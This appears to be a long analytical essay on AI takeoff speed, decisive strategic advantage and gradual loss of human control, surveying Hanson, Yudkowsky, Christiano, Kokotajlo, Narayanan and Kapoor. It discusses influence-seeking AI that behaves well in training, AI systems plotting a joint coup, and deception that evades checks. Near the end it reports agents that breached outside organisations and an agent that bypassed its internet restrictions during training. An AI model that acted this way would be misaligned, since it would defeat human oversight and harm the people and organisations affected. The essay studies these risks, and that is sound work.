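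The blogger Zvi was less surprised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and thinks people at the companies had been saying so for some time. He quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index of work that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of the year. Extending the trend means assuming that the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first, but the tasks people still do are presumably the ones models are worst at.

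A much larger group of experts expects far slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, and the median expert expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in 2050. The institute's superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had a median of 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The typical expert therefore saw roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) that it would arrive by 2050.

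The definition was also strict, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that ran Anthropic's research without help but was a mediocre lawyer wouldn't qualify, so someone could expect automated AI research in 2028 and still answer 2050. The definition explains only some of the disagreement, because Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence, which would meet almost any definition, more than twenty years earlier.

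The experts gave their answers before METR had started work at Anthropic, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert substantially underestimated progress. People much closer to the subject underestimated it too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But these underestimates are a poor reason to accept a date within the year, because the extrapolation assumes the pace will keep rising, and the public evidence so far contains one doubling.

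## Would one system pull ahead of all the others?

METR's finding concerns a single company. Suppose Anthropic used to improve at the same rate as its rivals and now improves twice as fast, while they continue at the old rate. Its lead then grows by a month every month. If the rivals have sped up too, everyone reaches powerful AI sooner and no company pulls ahead. Premises 4 and 6 require one project to come out of takeoff well ahead and then stay ahead. People were debating whether to expect that long before anyone had data.

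### Thousands of small insights or a few big ones

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the best-known argument over this question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) consists mostly of those posts. "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap far beyond everything around it.

Hanson began with an imaginary firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that are each useful for improving the others. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work, and then turned to the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who he thought had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext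 and video conferencing. But the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at building more tools, and a few years later Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team broke up.

Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are never enough. Most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart do much better.

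Hanson also listed what makes the best competitor in a field much better than the rest. The gap widens when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when one win makes the next easier, and when the first to take a resource can easily keep it. It narrows when firms buy from each other, share standards and leak information. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry spread their benefits more widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaks.

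Yudkowsky accepted all these factors and added one he called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, yet four chimpanzees don't add up to one person. A modest change in design can therefore greatly change ability, and an AI might redesign itself or acquire a thousand times more hardware. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic models treated minds as sealed boxes that behaved like people but cost less to make. He pictured a small team combining published research with some deep insights of its own to build an AI that could reprogram itself. In a 2011 debate he called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had taken from someone else.

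The two disagreed less about speed than one might expect. Hanson guessed that an economy run by machine intelligence could double every week to month, but he expected many parties to share in the growth. He has kept to that view. AI Impacts records him arguing later that most innovation is "lots of little things", and that progress in academic fields, judged by citations per paper, doesn't come in big lumps. In *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022), he added that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a new thing before working out how to control it, and that someone in the year 1000 could have done little useful thinking about how to regulate cars.

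Hanson and Yudkowsky have each been right about something. Hanson liked Cyc, a project that entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and general learning methods have left it far behind, which supports Yudkowsky. But the leading models come out of enormous data centres rather than one machine in a basement, and several companies make models of similar quality, which supports Hanson. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is about as close as AI has come to a single deep insight, and all of Google's main rivals built on it. So even where Hanson was wrong to expect small insights, he was right that ideas leak to competitors, and a big idea that everyone can copy gives nobody a lasting lead. Neither man's record is much evidence about AI that can redesign itself without people, because nobody has built one.

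### Does a weaker version always come first?

Christiano reached a conclusion close to Hanson's through an economic argument. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would probably have bought an AI that could only transform it, and the buyer would have made enormous profits in the meantime. A slightly weaker AI would also have given its owner a large military advantage, which the owner could use to seize the stronger one. On this view, the last step before superintelligence happens in a world full of systems that are nearly as good.

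He also responded to the argument about chimpanzees. Evolution didn't select for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could appear suddenly. But engineers are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano in a chat whose transcript they published. Yudkowsky agreed that weaker versions of a technology come first but denied that they have nearly the same effects. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that a small gain in ability could completely change how an AI behaves, because an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has every reason to wait to act until it can hide all of it. His main forecast was that the world economy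 would keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

He also used the example of a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 more, the reaction dies away, and if they lead to 1,001, it grows. After 10,000 generations, the shrinking reaction has about 0.005% of its original number of neutrons and the growing one has about 22,000 times its original number. The example shows that a tiny difference in design can decide the outcome, but not that the outcome arrives quickly, because that depends on how long each generation takes. Neutrons get through 10,000 generations very fast, but at one generation a month, the same number would take more than 800 years.

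Christiano gave a similar reply. He argued that at some point AI will make people and machines together twice as good at AI research, and that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He thought AI should overtake people when it is improving about as fast as they are, and saw no reason to expect this to happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. But he thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started using it.

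The table compares some of what they said in 2021 with what had happened by late 2026.

| Expectation in 2021 | Whose | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coding assistants gradually become good and speed up programming well before anything drastic happens | Christiano | Largely happened |
| Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, improves in jumps and attracts imitators | Yudkowsky | Imitators came, but METR's horizons rose fairly smoothly |
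| AI investment, and probably revenue, reaches trillions of dollars before takeoff | Christiano | Investment is very large, but revenue is far below trillions |
| World output never doubles in four years before AI ends the world | Yudkowsky | Undecided, with growth still about 3% a year |

In November 2021 they also gave odds on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. AI did win gold in 2025, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now favour the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's forecast, but only by about two to one.

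Overall, the approach to human-level AI has looked more like Christiano's picture. Yudkowsky's confident claims, though, were about what happens later, once AI is well past human level. Christiano himself gave a sudden takeoff roughly a 30% chance.

### A lead in time and a lead in power

Smooth progress doesn't guarantee an even race. When everybody improves quickly, being slightly ahead on the calendar can mean being far ahead in ability. If capability doubles every *d* months and one project is *L* months ahead of another, then

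ratio of their capabilities = 2^(*L*/*d*).

If capability doubles every year, a system with a four-month lead is 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as capable as the one behind it. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 2⁴, or 16, times as capable.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Four months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
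| One year | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |

Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, built an argument on this effect in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's slogan that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world.

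His evidence came from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships had arrived. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the entire world of 1910 about nine times out of ten. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and everything moves 10 to 100 times faster during takeoff, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough.

The usual objection is that one project can't discover more than the rest of the world put together. Kokotajlo replied that it doesn't have to. If ten projects each make ten discoveries a month and only one keeps its discoveries secret, then after a year the other nine can each use 1,080 discoveries. The secretive project can use those and 120 of its own, so it is ahead despite doing only a tenth of the work.

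Secrets do get out, but he doubted that leaks and spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. A company also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since DeepMind had never made a profit at the time and its parent company kept funding it. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early on. Rivals could form a coalition against the leader, but he thought AI research would be harder to share than trade, and a successful coalition would be a project with a decisive advantage.

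A few months later, Kokotajlo realised that the argument had a serious flaw. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. The nine open projects in the example make 90 discoveries a month between them, so they need about 40 days to match the secretive project's 120 extra discoveries. If every project becomes ten times faster, they need four days. To stay 40 days ahead, the secretive project would then need a hoard of 1,200 discoveries.

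He compared the projects to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

The effect of a four-month lead also depends on why progress speeds up. Suppose the doubling time falls from a year to a month because each company's own AI is speeding up its research. The laggard still reaches each stage four months after the leader, so the leader's advantage grows from 1.26-fold to 16-fold. But if the speedup comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the lead shrinks to about ten days and the advantage stays at 1.26-fold.

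Much depends on how much of the leader's progress comes from inside the company. Kokotajlo's review suggested that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead. Automating AI research could make such a lead more likely, because a company can use its best models before anyone else. Hanson's leaks make it less likely. One commenter argued that leaks depend on people and institutions, which won't speed up as much as the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier revolutions, but he wasn't sure it would be enough to offset the shrinking.

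### How big are the leads now?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about four months behind the best models overall.

By Kokotajlo's conversion, seven weeks correspond to between one and 13 years of the Industrial Revolution, and four months to between three and 33. Only the top of the second range reaches the 30 years he thought necessary. With METR's time horizon reportedly doubling every 3.6 months, a model four months behind can manage tasks a little under half as long as the leading model can. That is a real commercial advantage, but far smaller than the advantage of an ironclad over a wooden fleet.

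Public rankings may make the race look closer than it is. They leave out unreleased models, such as the three at Anthropic that METR saw results for. Suppose one company releases its models six months after training them and another after two. If their newest public models score the same, the first company is four months ahead. Rankings can also exaggerate a lead, if the company that looks behind waits longer to release its models. Benchmarks also have maximum scores, so two models that both score 98% may differ a lot on harder work.

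There is also some evidence that companies are disclosing less, as Kokotajlo predicted. One of Anthropic's founders defended the cuts to METR's report by saying that the details would show competitors how to go faster. Outsiders see the lead change every seven weeks, but they see only what companies choose to make public. Still, this would begin to look like the run-up to a singleton only if a company hid a very large lead for a very long time while rivals kept overtaking its public models, and nothing published so far shows a lead of that size.

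### What if the next kind of AI is different?

All these figures are about language models. Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, thinks the danger lies in a different kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he argues that the human brain has a fairly simple core method of learning, which lets people work out new things without copying anyone who already knows them. Nobody has found that method yet. An AI that used it might look unimpressive until it was nearly finished and then need very little further work to surpass people. Byrnes guessed that this work would take 30 person-years of research or less.

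A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in under four months. A competitor four months behind, which is a normal gap today, could be too late to catch up. Byrnes also expects such an AI to need little hardware, perhaps one chip for each human equivalent, so a small group could run many copies. It might arrive in a world much like the present one, without the years of nearly-as-good systems that Christiano expects. This is essentially Yudkowsky's basement scenario, with the missing insight coming from neuroscience.

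Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, doubts that the change would be so abrupt. He thinks even a new kind of AI would be weak and inefficient at first, and people would combine it with language models rather than start from scratch. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer's graphics chip, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. The new method would then become part of the existing trend, perhaps making it steeper.

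Both sides are guessing about a method that doesn't exist. The human brain proves that a very general learner can run on about 20 watts, but it doesn't show how many person-years of work separate a useless imitation from a working one. Greenblatt's objection would fail if a half-finished version were useless, as half an encryption key is, but most advances in machine learning have been of some use before they were finished. Even so, Byrnes's scenario is the best reason not to treat the seven-week gap as permanent, since a close race between language models doesn't mean the next race will be close.

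### Would the defenders keep up?

A leader also has to be able to use its lead against everyone else. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while other people's defences stay roughly where they were. He pointed out that medicine in the scenario can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a dozen engineered diseases that spread quietly through the world's cities.

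Buterin listed the defences that such a world should have. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold. Passive tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity, and 15 divided by 18 is less than one, so an outbreak would die out. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps and sensors in buildings.

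He made similar arguments about computer security and persuasion. A superhuman bug-finder is dangerous when only the attacker has one, but if everybody has one, developers can find the bugs before they release the software. A person facing a superhuman persuader could have a slightly weaker AI on their own side. These defenses don't have to work perfectly, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of partly failing.

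The 18-fold figure depends on nearly everyone having the equipment. If patchy installation meant that ventilation cut transmission only twofold and testing only 1.5-fold, the total reduction would be 4.5-fold, and each measles patient would still infect more than three people. Slowing the spread from person to person also helps less if the attacker releases the disease in many places at once. The delays that make AI slow to act in the physical world also slow defenders, who have to refit millions of buildings with the owners' permission, while an attacker only has to prepare the attack.

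Buterin's argument is stronger for software, because a patch can reach millions of machines in a day. But someone has to approve and install it, which may take a hospital months. If an attacker's model is seven weeks ahead of any model the defenders can use, the attacker has seven weeks to exploit bugs the defenders can't yet find, plus however long the defenders take to install the patches.

Buterin says his argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and they must not all depend on the leading AI. The leader must be unable to break into everyone's defences at once. It also mustn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead. His reply is strong against a 1.26-fold advantage and weak against a 16-fold one that keeps growing, and it doesn't establish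 which to expect. It does show that a decisive advantage depends partly on choices other people make beforehand, such as how widely they spread good defensive tools. The defenders also need the second-best AI on their side, which competition alone doesn't guarantee.

### Slower ways to the top

A singleton needs lasting supremacy, and a sudden leap is only one way to get it. Suppose two states start with equal economies, and AI lets one grow at 30% a year while the other grows at 20%. The first is twice as large after about nine years and ten times as large after 29, without a sudden jump in any year. The weaker state would see the gap growing and might copy the stronger one's methods, find allies or start a war. It would have far more opportunity to respond than in a fast takeoff, though it still might not succeed.

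Christiano doubts that a company could pull away from the world, but he told Kokotajlo that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to do so and eventually win a war easily. A state can take over private AI companies, spend at a loss for decades and forbid anyone on its territory to compete. States also have a motive. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi mentions superweapons that might give one of them military dominance, including drone swarms, decisive cyberweapons and new kinds of electromagnetic pulse. But a state with a monopoly at home becomes a singleton only if it can also stop foreign projects, by force, by treaty or by controlling the supply of advanced chips.

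A small group can also take over a large organisation from within. In the review of his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo said he had imagined a corporation gaining control of the United States government through technology-enhanced lobbying and activism, plus some underhand methods, rather than by fighting it. He thought AI systems would probably have gained control of the corporation first. Stalin did something similar over most of the 1920s, without any technological lead. He used his position as General Secretary to fill the Communist Party with loyal officials, and allied himself with one set of rivals against another. But he ruled only one country, so an AI or a company that copied him would need to do the same elsewhere or start with a state that could dominate the rest.

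Separate projects might also merge. Companies could combine because training has become too expensive to do alone, or governments could pool their work in an international project to end an arms race. The international project might be a good singleton in Bostrom's sense, or at least begin as one. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a successor that is supposed to keep the peace between their countries but later kills nearly everyone. The final step to a singleton in that story is an agreement between roughly equal rivals.

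The systems could form a coalition without their owners. In the comments on his review, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems deciding together that it was time to overturn the existing order, much as human conspirators launch a coup. No single system would have to be far ahead of the others. However, they would have to trust each other to share power afterwards, and each could gain by reporting the plot to people. Hanson expected AI systems to respect the law because they might lose its protection themselves if they joined together to break it. There is little evidence on whether systems from different companies would cooperate in this way, since the agents that cooperated in the Hugging Face attack all came from one company.

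## If progress is gradual and power is spread out, does the danger go away?

If no company, state or coalition of machines ever gets far ahead of the rest, and AI improves over decades with plenty of warning, then premises 3, 4 and 6 are false and the singleton scenario fails. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the catastrophic danger would disappear too. Other researchers have described ways people could still lose control of such a world without any machine seizing it.

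### The case for "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and that its largest effects on society will take decades to arrive. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

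They separate several things that people usually lump together as AI progress. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Diffusion* spreads those products through society, as individuals start to use them and then organisations, habits and laws adapt. Narayanan gives an example from programming in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay. The language model is the method, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps for themselves, and the later adaptation could be extreme personalisation. Each stage has its own delays, so a sudden jump in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

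Some of the delays come from caution. A widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because nobody could let an unproven car immediately drive millions of miles in traffic to learn. Other delays come from the need to reorganise. Electric motors did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, when factory owners had learned to redesign whole buildings around production lines.

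The essay also distinguishes intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools. On this view, comparing an AI with an unaided person makes little sense, because the people it would have to overpower would have AI too.

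The usual argument for danger is that growing capability gives AI systems power, which then lets them escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing. They would prevent AI systems from getting dangerous amounts of power, whereas many safety researchers try to give powerful systems the right goals. Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering, such as giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and installing automatic cut-offs. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work, partly because a badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth buying.

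If harm comes mainly from the use of AI, and use spreads slowly, society has time to build what Narayanan and Kapoor call *resilience*, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. Email filters can catch AI-written scams, and suppliers can screen orders for dangerous genetic material. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer many such defences to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because that concentration would make a leak or failure at one company more damaging.

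"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning its true probability might be zero. It argues that if an AI sent to fetch paperclips stole them to save time, people would stop using it long before they put it in charge of anything important.

The essay presents its scenario as the median outcome and gives no probabilities. It also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that the subject needs a deeper analysis. This is a large gap in an argument for calm, because armed forces may feel they can't wait for decades of cautious testing, and much of what they do is secret.

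### Which adopters set the pace?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks this picture comes from watching the most careful users. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, points out that a hospital may take years to buy a sepsis predictor while its doctors are already asking a chatbot about their patients. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Just before the group began writing, the social network X updated its chatbot, which then called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

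The *AI 2027* story requires only the AI companies, the government and the armed forces to adopt AI. A company that trains a better model can use it for AI research immediately, without first having to persuade a hospital to adopt it or rebuild a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that giving people access to a tool is very different from changing how they work. Almost a year after reasoning models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as AI use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

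The surveys asked different questions, so 76% and 12% could both be right. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence about the typical user, who is the one that matters for productivity and jobs. But the average speed of adoption is a poor guide to risks that one reckless company or one criminal could create, because it would still be slow if 99 hospitals were careful and one firm wasn't.

They made part of this concession themselves in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, so their case on misuse rests on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. They are fairly optimistic, because automated bug-finders became mainly defensive tools even though they have been far better than unaided people for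 years and anyone can download them. The transition was still rough, and in the early years of internet worms teenagers could knock large websites offline.

The same essay puts the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at no more than a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would therefore gain little time, and that governments should work on resilience instead. But the short gap also reduces the time that slow adoption was supposed to provide. A few months gives a school or small hospital very little time to find the money for better security, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American government's work on resilience as underwhelming.

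The two groups also disagree about what self-improving AI would change. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it to produce superintelligence, because an AI can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. Their forecast was about effects on society, so METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast doesn't refute it. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

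The AI Futures Project thinks better AI would weaken the outside obstacles too. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in months, so two decades of trials with self-driving cars may reflect how much data today's AI needs to learn anything. A commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles objected that learners lean and steer correctly without knowing how, which suggests they are reusing abilities that evolution gave them and that an AI might have to learn from scratch. Even so, an AI needs to learn a skill only once, because its owner can then copy the trained AI, and the head start evolution gave humans is no reason to think AI must always learn slowly.

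Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project thinks monitoring and restricted access will be very useful while AI is close to human level. But it doubts they would work against a much more capable system, and compares relying on them to using good passwords against a national spy agency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders also have AI and can examine the inside of the system they are checking. Whether that is enough depends on how well people can detect deception by a system smarter than they are, which nobody has been able to test.

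### Two slow failures

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* in 2019 because he thought a sudden takeover by one machine was unlikely. He still expected serious trouble, in two forms.

The first danger comes from judging AI by what people can measure. It is easy to measure whether an AI persuaded Bob to vote for Alice, but hard to tell whether it helped him decide wisely. AI gets better at both, but much faster at persuasion, because it can try thousands of approaches and keep what measurably works. Suppose a city gives its police an AI whose goal is to reduce complaints about crime. At first the AI helps to catch burglars, but later it finds that it can reduce complaints more easily by discouraging people from making them.

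People would notice the flaws in a measure and choose a better one, and for some time that would work. Eventually the system would become too complicated for anyone to understand without more AI, which would have its own measurable goals. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper", and doubted that there would ever be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that stopped would fall behind its rivals.

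Christiano's second form involves AI systems that seek influence. An AI with almost any aim has a reason to do well in training, because good results get it deployed. Training could therefore keep systems that seek influence alongside those that do what people intended, and the two might look the same. He didn't know how often this would happen, but thought it plausible that it would happen by default.

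Such systems don't need to be numerous at first. Suppose they start with 1% of the influence that all AI systems have, and their influence grows 20% a year relative to the rest. After 25 years they have about half of the total. If people find and remove a sixth of them every year, the share stays at 1%. If people remove only a tenth every year, the share reaches half after about 60 years. Slow growth gives people time, but only if they can tell which systems to remove.

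While people could still recover from a revolt, influence-seeking systems would do best by being useful. That could change during a war or a large cyberattack. A few automated systems might fail, the disruption would make others fail, and systems that had cooperated would then have more to gain from the aftermath than from staying useful. People could also lose control quietly. A general might give an order one day and find that the automated army ignores it.

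On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. Eventually they couldn't reverse this, because nearly all the "people" doing anything in the world wouldn't want it reversed. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, argued that the loss of control in such scenarios, which readers sometimes take to be peaceful, could involve overwhelming military force, since any army worth having would be robotic by then.

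Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a system has to prove reliable in small jobs before it gets a big one. This works well against an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but badly against one that behaves well in small jobs in order to get the big one. They regard detecting that kind of deception as an engineering problem.

The police example doesn't require deception, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay describes a real case like it. Social media companies trained algorithms to choose what people see, and competition from TikTok made its rivals rely on them more heavily. Researchers still argue over how much harm this did, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with self-driving cars, where a crash is obvious and the company suffers for it at once. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble social media, so the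 first of Christiano's failures remains possible wherever the harm is hard to trace.

### How people could stop mattering

Christiano's second failure requires AI with aims of its own, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way people could lose influence without it. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well because they needed people to function. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate control, but much of their influence comes from being needed, and they would lose that influence if AI took over most human work.

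In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Workers spend what they earn, so companies make what workers want. Suppose AI can do a job more cheaply than people. Companies that keep their human staff, or whose managers insist on approving every decision, lose business to companies that hand the work and the decisions to AI. Young people, expecting this, stop training for the job, which makes good workers harder to find and gives employers another reason to automate. Income that used to go to wages goes to whoever owns the AI, and production shifts towards what those owners, or the AI systems themselves, are buying.

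People might lose influence over the economy without feeling poorer. If the economy grows 20-fold while their share of income falls from nearly all of it to a tenth, they are twice as rich on average but have far less influence over what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In the *absolute* version, AI companies also bid for land and energy. If the prices of these rise fivefold, people with doubled incomes can afford only 40% as much of them as before, even though the economy looks highly successful.

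People who saw this happening could try to stop it through culture and politics. But AI would be competing with people in art and even in companionship, and a culture produced largely by AI might not encourage anyone to defend human work. Companies that profit from automation could also spend part of their growing wealth on shaping public opinion.

Governments would also have much less reason to listen to workers if most of their revenue came from taxing AI profits. A state that depends on taxing workers has to keep them productive and reasonably content. Without that dependence, it could use AI to influence what people believe and make it harder for them to organise. Its policies would then favour the companies that pay the taxes, so those companies would grow richer and people would have even less bargaining power.

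Nobody has to plot anything for this scenario to happen. Making each AI loyal to its owner doesn't solve the problem, since an owner who refuses to automate loses out to one who agrees. Spreading power among many companies and countries doesn't solve it either, because competition between them creates the pressure to automate. Kulveit and colleagues think the scenario could end with people unable to secure even food and energy, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

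*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming, sometimes without saying so, that technical progress in AI continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose their influence. That is a lot to assume, because AI depends on chip factories and power stations, and people who had lost their jobs would have good reason to vote against it, strike or cause damage while they still could. The resulting conflict might stop the process, but it might also be a different kind of disaster.

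Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people will stop being needed. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do. They worry a great deal about inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy, which they consider more important than AI takeover if AI is a normal technology. But they think these harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

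There is some historical evidence for both sides of the argument about the state. Many governments funded by oil have neglected their citizens' rights. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since, so good institutions can survive a change in how the government is funded. But Norway still needs its people as nurses, engineers and soldiers, and no country has yet stopped needing its people altogether.

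The argument is weakest where it requires AI to outcompete people at almost everything. Systems that complete 12% of a realistic set of office tasks are a long way from that. This gap is a reason to expect the process to start late or stop partway, with some professions displaced and others thriving. But it's little reason to expect safety if AI keeps improving, even slowly, because the mechanism doesn't depend on speed.

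The two sides may want some of the same policies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event, so much of the prevention would have to happen after AI is in use, by managing how it enters society and making sure people's needs are met. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience.

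### Agents that reached real systems

Real incidents have already tested the argument that people can keep ordinary AI under control. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. According to Anadolu Agency's report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. The public disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these tests, though Anthropic may have discovered some of the break-ins sooner. In late August, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

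OpenAI was also slow to see what its agents had done at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but according to OpenAI's own report, OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that the intruders were probably its agents. In September, another OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and, by 25 September, had announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

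Sceptics can point out that people stopped the intrusions, and no agent gained lasting control of anything. Hugging Face's own security team ended the attack there, as Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on defences outside the AI would suggest. Both companies then took time to fix their controls, even though they were racing each other. Misconfigured tests are also an ordinary mistake, and engineers know how to make them rarer.

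The timing is harder to reconcile with their view. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, and that society can prepare during the long interval before it is widely used. These agents reached outside systems while their makers were still training or testing them, so slow adoption did not protect the victims. The companies that failed to contain them have some of the best-informed security staff in the field, and an average business would probably do worse. Long delays before disclosure also kept outsiders from learning from the failures or checking their own systems. None of this required superintelligence, and an agent actively trying to stay hidden might have gone unnoticed for longer.

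### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

In November 2026 the economist Noah Smith argued that the debate over an intelligence explosion matters less than both sides assume. He thinks that if an explosion is possible, it will happen, because the advantages of better AI are so great that not every country will give them up. Halving the pace of progress might delay the explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He also doubts that anyone could make an explosion safe, since alignment research would immediately fall behind.

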